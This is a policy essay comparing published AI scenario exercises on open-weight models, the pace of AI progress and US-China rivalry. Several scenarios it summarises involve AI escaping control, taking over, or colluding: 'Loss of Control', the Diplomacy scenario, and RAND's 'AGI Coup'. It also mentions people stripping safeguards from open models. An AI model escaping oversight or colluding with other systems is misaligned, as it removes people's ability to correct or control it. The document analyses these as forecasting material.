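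The Centre's printed notation differs from its written explanation. It rules out powerful open-weight models combined with *failed* guardrails, which would remove the dangerous futures and keep the harmless ones. This is probably a mistake, since the stories follow the written explanation. But reversing the notation would not fix the rule, because the guardrails factor covers only closed models and biological design tools. None of the nine factors records whether anyone misuses open models. According to Ritchey, one strength of morphological analysis is that analysts find vague concepts when they check them against each other, so they should have noticed the problem with the guardrails factor.

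Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means changing a judgement and seeing what else changes. Without the open-weight rule, 280 combinations survive instead of 210. The rule therefore removes a quarter of what the others leave, and half of all the remaining futures with powerful open-weight models. The effect on the stories is easy to see:

| Scenario | Endings | What happens to open-weight models |
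|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI progress stalls | A Bright Winter: AI becomes a cheap, everyday tool | Companies release older or smaller models, and people use them safely |
| | Decentralised Mayhem: a late breakthrough leads to a wave of cybercrime | A company releases a leading model, and others strip out its safeguards |
| Big AI: a few US companies dominate | The Agent Economy: growth with rising unemployment; Silicon Blackmail: companies dictate terms to governments | Investors and liability fears keep the best models closed |
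| Diplomacy: an AI escapes control and alarms governments | Licensed Utopia: a treaty licenses developers; Unstable Pause: cooperation frays | The US and China ban open models above 10²⁷ calculations |
| Arms Race: the US and China build secret state projects | Hot War: war over Taiwan; Multipolar World: an armed standoff | Chinese companies stop releasing their models |
| Take-off: AI improves itself | The Cognitive Revolution: abundance under AI management; Loss of Control: AI takes over | Leading open models spread, cyberattacks surge, and terrorists release a virus |

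Powerful open-weight models spread in three of the ten endings, and people seriously misuse them in all three. A Bright Winter includes part of the missing future. Open models keep prices low, and communities adapt them to their own languages and needs. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations defend themselves, and nobody uses AI to make a new bioweapon. However, these open models are older or smaller than the best closed ones, and progress as a whole has stalled. Take-off also has a calmer period in 2027, when open models increase cybercrime but most organisations cope. This period does not last. The endings are not evidence that open models are safe only while they are weak, because the Centre decided beforehand to leave out the counterexamples. Readers who compare the endings will probably still draw that conclusion, and it may be true.

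The excluded future was plausible when the Centre published its scenarios. Twenty days later, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary*, for the same organisation, that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They also reported that an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had overtaken one of Anthropic's best closed models on combined benchmarks. They warned against treating the lack of a catastrophe as evidence of safety, since a released model cannot be recalled.

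A realistic version of the missing future would still include some misuse. Casper (2025) reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had been deliberately altered to remove their safeguards, and that offenders prefer open models for making images of child sexual abuse. In the working draft *AI security policy*, ekr (2026) judges that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, but considers open-weight models from trusted developers critically important, partly because users of hosted models must send the provider their data. Misuse on this scale is serious, but it is far below the Centre's threshold of a million deaths or 100 billion in damage. Neither Decentralised Mayhem nor Take-off describes misuse that clearly reaches that threshold.

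The Centre's choice is reasonable, because governments need more preparation for a wave of cyberattacks than for a future in which open models turn out well, and readers can absorb only a limited number of scenarios. But officials also use scenarios to judge a policy's drawbacks, and the drawbacks of restricting open models are greatest in the future that the Centre left out. The Big AI endings show one such drawback, the power that closed models give to a few companies. No ending shows what people would lose if governments banned powerful open models that were doing little harm.

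The Centre for Future Generations' own recommendations go beyond restricting open models. The Centre's *The closing window for AI governance* recommends defences that adapt to new threats, rather than only controlling access. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. The Centre's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes steering the EU's public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European developers of open-weight models. That plan would be most useful in the future that the scenarios exclude, so they are a poor test of it.

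Readers can construct the missing future, in which the safeguards on open models hold, by changing one event in Decentralised Mayhem. The company OmniAI releases a powerful open model with new safeguards, which a research group breaks in December 2027. Cyberattacks follow, and the US, the EU and China ban the publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a ban that by then seems overdue. If the safeguards had held, the ban would have prevented little, and European public services would have lost access to new versions of the models that let them keep sensitive data under their own control.

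## The speed of AI progress

The speed of AI progress is the most common axis in the comparison above, partly because jobs, security and regulation all depend on what AI can do and when. Speed is also easy to vary. Researchers publish long series of benchmark scores and computing budgets, so an author can extend a trend line and make it steeper or flatter. Nobody has such a line for public trust or the competence of ministries. Faster AI may also be a politically safer subject for an official body, because a scenario with a hostile ally or a failing ministry would draw complaints from either one.

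The "pace" of AI progress can mean three things. A timeline is the date when AI reaches some level, usually rough human ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes far beyond people. Capability by a fixed year is how advanced AI is in, say, 2030. If AI matches people in 2040 and far surpasses them a month later, the timeline is long and the takeoff is fast, but a scenario exercise that ends in 2030 would show slow progress. If AI matches people in 2029 and takes another fifteen years to far surpass them, the same exercise would show fast progress, although governments would have much more time to react after AI matched people.

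Some writers also measure takeoff from an earlier point. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* examines whether human-level AI will come as "a bolt from the blue" or whether AI nearly as capable will exist many years before it.

Scenario exercises that describe the speed of AI progress may not vary the same thing. *AI 2027* has a short timeline and a fast takeoff, with milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence falling within months of each other. The Centre for Future Generations kept two measures of capability among its nine factors and dropped sudden takeoff. The OECD fixes the year and varies how capable AI is by then, as does the UK Government on its capability axis.

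### The OECD's four classes

Hobbs and colleagues published their OECD paper on 3 February 2026, using information available up to October 2025. They reviewed the literature, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The result is four broad classes of future, each with a historical precedent:

- In Progress Stalls, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best of 2025. The precedent is the passenger aircraft, which got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stuck at about 500 knots.
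- In Progress Slows, AI handles well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, as a useful assistant whose work people still review. The precedent is the discovery of antibiotics.
- In Progress Continues, AI does many month-long professional projects, provided they are purely digital. The precedent is Moore's law.
- In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work. The precedent is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially for two decades.

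Hobbs and colleagues describe each class using nine indicators that the OECD developed to compare AI with people. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. They include metacognition, which means checking one's own reasoning and knowing how sure to be, and robotic intelligence, which means acting independently in a natural environment. The scores for Stalls are the ones the OECD gave the AI of late 2024.

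| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

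The main scenarios assume that different AI abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. Hobbs and colleagues relax that assumption in eight variants, two for each class.

| Variant | Class | Change from the class's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| B: Simple AI agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
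| C: Simple robots | Slows | Both physical indicators rise to 3 |
| D: Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 |
| E: Forgetful AI | Continues | Memory and problem solving fall to 3, social interaction to 2 |
| F: Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3, both physical indicators to 2 |
| G: Artificial general intelligence | Accelerates | All nine indicators stand at 5 |
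| H: Superintelligence | Accelerates | Both physical indicators stand at 5, the other seven above 5 |

The variants are useful because departments care about different AI abilities. A transport ministry would plan quite differently for C and F, whatever the overall speed of progress.

Hobbs and colleagues also give each class a number that anyone can check later. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task that AI completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. For software the starting figure is 137 minutes, and the length had been doubling about every seven months. In Stalls it doubles once more and stops, at about 4 hours. In Slows each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, which gives 2 days by mid-2030. In Continues the seven-month rhythm holds and gives 24 days. In Accelerates each doubling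 comes 10% faster, and the length passes a month, where the authors stop counting because they expect the measure to break down. (They count a month as 43,830 minutes, so these are 24-hour days. "2 days" means about 48 hours of human work, more than a working week.)

They call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show that changing it can shift the date when AI would reach the Accelerates level by ten years. AI would reach that level in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doublings didn't speed up.

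The authors attach no probabilities to the four classes and don't claim that they cover every possibility. For instance, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. But they report that the experts, when asked what they expected in 2030, described levels matching Slows and Continues. Readers will probably see these middle two classes as the likely ones, even though every expert thought a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in predicting the outcome.

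The classes differ only in AI capability. Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, investment, public opinion and geopolitical fragmentation, but only as influences of uncertain direction and size on the pace of progress. They write that Stalls could come from technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution, or policy that halts development on purpose or by accident. The cause matters when testing a policy, because a subsidy for AI adoption might do well if the technology has merely matured but fail if the public has turned against it. The classes also leave out alignment. In Accelerates, AI works towards broad strategic goals that it can revise, but the reader has to decide whether its developers intended those goals. Anyone who tests a policy on these classes has to add assumptions about politics, geopolitical rivalry and alignment, and two departments that add different ones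 could reach different conclusions.

Hobbs and colleagues also contributed the OECD scenarios to the International AI Safety Report 2026, so other documents may have the same scale and starting point.

### OpenAI's two-by-two

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), considered two kinds of pace, whether timelines to AGI are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

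In this argument, shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier. They also seemed likely to leave a smaller compute overhang, which is spare computing power that lets AI leap ahead as soon as a better method arrives. A smaller overhang would slow takeoff, giving researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment and everyone else time to adapt.

This is not a proper grid, because the argument makes takeoff speed depend partly on the timeline. If the axes were independent, long timelines with a slow takeoff would look at least as safe, since people would have the same time during takeoff and more time before it. Altman's preference needs that quadrant to be unlikely, and it needs several other things to be true:

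- The leading developers must actually coordinate. A reader commenting on Altman's text objected that releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and sharpened the race at the same time.
- Early success must not itself create the overhang. It may well do so, because successful products attract money for chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.
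- Safety must be a problem that yields to experiments on powerful systems. If alignment is very hard, extra months of takeoff may not be enough.
- Takeoff must depend more on chips than on AI's own contribution to research.

Even in 2023, the last condition was in some tension with the rest of the text, because Altman expected the final stages to come quickly once AI could speed up its own development, even if the transition began slowly.

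There is now some evidence on that contribution. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models, on one task in a pilot study. It is far from a measure of takeoff speed, but a takeoff would consist of many such gains if they kept feeding into the next model.

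OpenAI has changed its view of AI takeoff speed twice. The company wrote, as The Decoder reported, that it no longer expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one breakthrough and saw it as a continuous process. This moved OpenAI from treating takeoff speed as something that varies towards treating it as fixed. By autumn 2026 its leaders were worried about speed again. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown, and according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman held that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast the company moves.

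In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. On a podcast a week later, Sam Altman asked for "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go", referring to AI that improves itself without human input (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read OpenAI's statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because Altman wants the limits to rise over time and nobody has yet set a level.

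In 2023, Altman wrote about takeoff speed mostly as something that would happen to the world, though he did mention slowing down at critical moments. In 2026, he proposes setting the pace. Most scenario authors treat pace as outside anyone's control, so they can't test a policy that limits it, because the policy would change the variable that distinguishes their scenarios.

### The scale after one year

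The low end of the OECD's scale was out of date before the paper appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that in mid-January the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time. That was already slightly longer than the Stalls scenario gives for 2030, three weeks before Hobbs and colleagues published. By early March, METR's estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. The OECD's fastest curve reaches 12 hours about 15 months after the starting point, whereas Opus 4.6 reached it within about five months of the October cut-off.

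The estimate is rough because the benchmark has few very long tasks, and its uncertainty range is 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours lies above the Stalls plateau, and the fastest curve would have needed more than eight months to reach it. Cotra, who now works at METR, was also surprised. On 14 January she forecast a length of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Seven weeks later she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

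Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The OECD's curves treat every doubling as an equal step. Given Fithian's result, one might have expected doublings to slow once AI passed 30 minutes, which makes the jump in early 2026 more striking.

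AI has progressed even further in mathematics. In the Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but still struggles with novel problems. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the effect on mathematicians as disarray. The proof came more than three years before 2030, so it rules out the low end of the scale, where AI makes no breakthroughs of its own before then. Even Slows, where AI reaches "researcher-level structured reasoning" in mathematics by 2030, is too low for this ability.

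Hobbs and colleagues correctly expected the fastest progress in tasks with answers that are easy to verify, such as mathematics, because developers can train on those most easily. Their variant A, a stall in which AI gets better at mathematics and coding and little else, allows for some of this progress but raises problem solving only to 3 out of 5.

Measures of general capability have not levelled off either. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Hobbs and colleagues had cited an estimate that growth in the computing power used to train models to reason would probably slow by 2026, but any such slowdown is not visible in the index.

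Nobody can convert 174 into a score from 1 to 5, because the index doesn't define a human level. Scores for the same model also change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166 in October. Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), which may account for the difference. A scenario author who adopts an outside index should record the date of the reading along with the score.

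AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure as measuring them becomes more important. Cotra notes that the strongest models have nearly saturated METR's software benchmark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's proposed limits will face the same difficulty, because a capability threshold depends on a reliable test.

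### Slow scenarios as cautious baselines

A slow scenario assumes both a rate of progress and a level of capability. Stalls assumes that progress stops at the 2025 level. Progress could still stop, but no longer at that level. A planner who reads the paper in December 2026 and uses Stalls as the cautious case is preparing for AI weaker than the AI already on sale. A claim that a policy "works in all four futures" now includes one future that can no longer happen.

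Whether a low estimate of AI progress is cautious depends on the decision. A finance ministry that budgets for savings from AI is prudent to assume weak AI, because it then won't spend money it may never have. For a cyber security agency, the same assumption is reckless. In Stalls, AI loses track of long tasks and works poorly as an independent agent. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. An agency that had based its patching deadlines on the low estimate would have set them too late.

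A fairly simple fix is to define the slow future as a stall from the date of the workshop, list what AI could do on that date, and replace the list whenever someone reuses the scenarios. The top of the scale also needs attention. Seven of the nine indicators are already at 5, the maximum, in Accelerates, so for those abilities the scale can't distinguish AI that matches people from AI far beyond them.

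Several slower futures remain plausible given AI capabilities in late 2026. One is slow diffusion, in which AI is very capable but organisations take years to reorganise around it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two top the index. An employer in that position uses AI to assist its employees and still needs them. Evidence on use points the other way, however: *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled and that prices were plunging. But individuals can take up a tool much faster than a hospital or a tax office can redesign its work. The OECD's indicators can't distinguish these futures, because they measure what the best systems can do, not who uses them.

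AI may also progress more slowly at physical work. In the OECD's figures, the length of time a car can drive itself without human help doubles every 20 months, compared with every seven months for the length of software tasks. Robots score 2 in both its Stalls and Slows scenarios. Power supply could begin to limit the largest training runs around 2030.

A slowdown could also be deliberate. Landymore reports that on the day of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He postponed the first training stage of the company's next model by at least six weeks and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are small, but a larger one would produce a future that Hobbs and colleagues put in the same class as a technical plateau. The two need separate scenarios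 because under an agreed limit, unlike after a technical plateau, somebody could still build the stronger system, so governments would have to find out whether anyone is trying.

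## Openness, concentration and rivalry between states

An agreed limit on AI progress works only if everyone who can build the strongest systems accepts it. That depends on concentration (how many developers are at the frontier), openness (whether outsiders can download their models) and rivalry (how the governments involved treat each other). Each can change while the other two stay the same, but scenario authors often use one as a proxy for another, and the comparison table above puts openness and concentration in a single column.

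Openness can easily change while concentration and rivalry stay the same. Anthropic writes in *2028* (2026) that AI labs in China seem to be moving from open releases to keeping their best models proprietary. If that continues, people outside China will lose access to the strongest Chinese models, but the same labs will be at the frontier and relations between Washington and Beijing will be no better.

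*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Feldman (2026), describes a future in which the United States and China are racing to superintelligence and the American government has to choose between one central project and several competing labs. The choice changes only how concentrated development is, since the models stay secret and the race continues either way.

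Rivalry eased a little in May 2026, when the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judges in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that this improved the prospects for AI diplomacy, but the meeting did not change the number of frontier labs or which models were available.

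Officials who treat all "decentralised" futures alike may prepare for the wrong problem, because AGI can spread for different reasons. In The Wild Frontier, one of the futures in RAND's report on AGI, the technology spreads to many actors because companies publish powerful models, because thieves steal them, or because AGI turns out to be cheap to build. A government can regulate publication and help companies guard against theft, but it can do little to stop the spread if building AGI is cheap.

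### RAND's eight futures for AGI

In that report, Pavel and colleagues combine the geopolitical axis described earlier with a second axis, which is whether several actors race to develop AGI or a single actor leads.

| Future | Development | Who gains | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The US | The US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and together deny rivals the chips |
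| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries | AGI stays expensive, so the US and China lead, and end up roughly equal |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Neither side | AGI is cheap or easy to copy, and states lose control of it |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development halts | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade |
| The New '90s | One actor | The US | AI favours attackers, so the US government takes direct control of it |
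| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | China | AGI suits authoritarian rule, while automation and disinformation weaken the US |
| The AGI Coup | One actor | Neither side | AGI systems escape control and work together |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | Development halts | China fears falling behind for good and turns to force |

The RAND team chose these futures for the size of their impact, not their likelihood. They started with a handful of outcomes, such as a "New Renaissance" under effective controls, and showed them to their interviewees. The interviewees regularly named centralisation as an important influence, so the team made it an axis.

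Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development, but their scenario grid cannot support that. Each of the four outcomes appears once with a single leader and once with several actors, so the degree of centralisation does not predict who gains. That depends on other assumptions, such as whether allies cooperate on chips or whether AGI suits authoritarian governments. Centralisation may well be crucial, since many experts think so, but its importance was a premise of the exercise.

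The rows also don't separate the scenarios cleanly. The AGI Coup is in the single-leader row, although a few companies race each other in the story. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not fully independent, because geopolitical decisions also affect how centralised development becomes.

They make no specific policy recommendations but draw three implications. Alliances and American leadership in research and talent help in the futures that favour the United States, and work on safety and alignment may be necessary on any path. The safety advice is the best supported, since AGI that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. The leadership advice rests on the futures in which leadership turns out well, but in Mushroom Cloud Computing, China's alarm at a growing American lead starts the crisis.

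Pavel and colleagues considered a world in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else. They included it in their first two outcomes rather than treating it separately, because such gains tend to favour one side. A separate account would have been one of the most useful for governments outside the two blocs.

### What the AI companies vary

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026 to argue for tighter American controls on China's access to AI. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 in both of its scenarios. In one, the United States tightens the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China overcomes that gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

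The argument rests on computing power, because a lab with more of it can run more experiments, find better algorithms and so extend its lead. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Where Chinese labs are close behind, Anthropic attributes this to their talent and two workarounds. They get access to American chips by smuggling them in or using data centres abroad, and they practise distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic therefore recommends closing the loopholes on chips, punishing distillation, and promoting American AI abroad.

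American policy and the size of the American lead vary together in this set of scenarios. In no scenario does China keep up despite tighter American controls, or the United States stay well ahead after relaxing them. Readers cannot use the two scenarios to test the recommendations, because the scenarios diverge on whether Washington follows those recommendations.

Sullivan and Feldman build eight possible worlds from three yes-or-no questions: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows. They consider chip controls essentially useless if copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, but think the controls still gain time if it is easy because of theft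 or distillation. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, controls could even do harm, and the United States might do better to open-source safe versions of its systems.

Anthropic's advice therefore depends on copying being hard for anyone who lacks American chips. Anthropic defends that assumption with evidence, including complaints from Chinese executives about the chip shortage. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, instead likens the company's position to religious faith in unquestioned beliefs.

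Anthropic also argues that a wide American lead would allow more caution, because a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. This confuses concentrating the frontier in one country with ending rivalry. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the frontier labs are few and all American, but they would still compete with each other, so a lead over China would remove only one source of pressure to hurry.

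OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, signed by Sam Brannen of its Intelligence and Investigations team, is a proper grid. It covers two years and varies computing power and the adoption of AI:

- In America's AI Century, the US builds computing power on a huge scale and leads in adoption.
- In The US Standard, American construction slows and China gains computing power, but the world still prefers American AI because of trust, innovation and alliances.
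- In China's AI+ World, the US keeps building, but China wins customers on cost and customisation.
- In Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, China leads in both, helped by relaxed export controls and an American slowdown.

OpenAI's scenarios include futures with similar computing power but different adoption, which Anthropic's pair does not allow. The drawback is that OpenAI recommends much less than Anthropic does. It advises watching China's progress on chips, each side's market share abroad, and adoption at home. It concludes that the US has a clear path to lasting leadership but should not underestimate China.

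The grid assumes that only "two countries in the world can build AI at scale," and neither axis changes this. Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, goes further in *A Race for the World*, an interview with the Brunswick Review. He calls the contest a "zero-sum game" over about $175 billion of global infrastructure funding, which he says will go to projects backed by either the US or China. He leaves out projects that other countries might back themselves.

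*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), by other OpenAI staff, treats the number of powers as an open question that depends on the resources AI requires. If important capabilities need far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If they need very little, small groups could develop destabilising military capabilities. A scenario author could vary the resources required from one scenario to the next.

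### The case for two powers and the case against

Four assumptions recur in these exercises: two countries lead, the others follow, Taiwan is stable or has a single crisis, and the rivalry never ends.

| Exercise | Countries other than the US and China | Taiwan | Relations in the friendliest future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Europe and Japan also build AGI in one future; elsewhere they are mostly allies or markets | Tension in Cold War 2, Chinese threats in Mushroom Cloud Computing | A treaty that both powers evade |
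| Anthropic | Chip suppliers, allies and customers | No crisis | The US uses its lead as leverage over China |
| OpenAI, four futures | Customers to win | No crisis | A contest for market share |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Partners and customers | No crisis | China stops racing but still copies and sells |

The argument that there are only two AI powers rests on computing power and capital. Kahl writes in *Foreign Affairs* that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, and that the American giants plan to spend trillions more. Money alone is not enough to build a frontier model. Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, defines sovereignty in AI as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy the most capable systems, and sees two nations dominating.

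Segal warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers will never catch up with the leaders if models keep needing huge resources and AI starts improving itself. In a RAND model of competing blocs, the gaps between blocs grow irreversibly under some conditions and close under others.

If Kahl's figures are right and American and Chinese companies hold about 80% of the computing power, everyone else holds about 20%, which is twice China's share. The owners of that 20% would have to pool it to count as a power. Still, anyone who considers China a great AI power because of its computing power alone has to explain why the rest of the world is only a market.

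Countries that train no frontier models can also determine whether American policy works. Anthropic lists companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands among those whose technology goes into advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues write that the US cannot keep such chips from its adversaries without its allies' cooperation.

An American chip rule from November 2026 brings the countries that host data centres into the rivalry between the US and China. In May, Anthropic complained that Alibaba and ByteDance could train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, because export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting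 GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Many of those data centres are in other countries, so enforcement will depend partly on operators and governments there.

The rule also makes Anthropic's argument easier to test, because it puts part of its advice into effect. If Chinese labs depend on American chips, their progress should now slow, and there is an early sign that it might. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind in late 2027 despite strict enforcement, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

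The chip rule cannot withdraw models already public, and American companies are using them. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November that startups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and build up American open models.

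Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes this. In the favourable one, Chinese companies compete for market share only in a narrow group of autocracies, and in the other they do best in the poorer markets of the global South. It is also hard to place on OpenAI's adoption axis, because when an American company runs a Chinese model on American chips, it is hard to say which country has gained an adopter. Rivalry between the governments hardened in the same month, so openness and rivalry were moving separately. Businesses using cheap open models without a catastrophe also resembles the combination that the Centre for Future Generations left out.

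The United States and China may not be competing for the same thing. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* describes the American economy as increasingly a bet on deep learning, and China as having a profoundly different idea of the competition. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has moved from restricting China's access to technology towards contesting control of the global AI ecosystem.

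Some critics question whether there is an AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that there was no real race between the United States and China at the time, and that American companies used the idea to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it has a finish line that would give the winner a permanent advantage. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, belief in a first-mover advantage led participants to give more aggressive advice.

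The two-power frame fairly describes who trains the strongest models in late 2026, but it is a poor basis for judging policies on chip exports, data centres or standards, because these need other countries to cooperate. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026) includes more actors in its economic scenarios without writing dozens of futures. It describes the behaviour of the United States, China and the European Union, and sorts the middle powers into three archetypes, one of which is "growing powers" with large domestic markets. AI scenarios could group other countries in a similar way, as chip suppliers, data-centre hosts and countries that depend on foreign models.

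### Taiwan as a constant

Much of the American lead in computing power depends on factories in Taiwan, within reach of the Chinese military. Anthropic names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the companies behind today's advanced chips, yet neither of its scenarios includes a conflict over Taiwan. A blockade would cut the chip supply on which the favourable scenario depends, whatever Washington had done about smuggling. The other exercises treat Taiwan in much the same way. The Centre for Future Generations includes a Taiwan crisis only during an arms race, and RAND's most serious Taiwan crisis results from China's fear of falling behind.

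The missing crisis matters because the recommended policies could make one more or less likely. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the overwhelming American advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Mushroom Cloud Computing describes a similar advantage, but there China sees its relative power declining and the US denying it advanced chips, and it may respond by threatening Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 when it faced economic sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it.

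Pruet and colleagues suggest how to tell which effect to expect. They imagine two nations, one permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with resources, the weaker nation has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by fighting than by waiting. If AI gives a decisive advantage suddenly, at some threshold, the weaker nation has a stronger incentive to strike first. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American labs release models in 2028 with sudden leaps in ability that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. That is much closer to the threshold case than the gradual one, so the claim about deterrence needs an argument that Anthropic does not give.

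### Rivalry in the most cooperative futures

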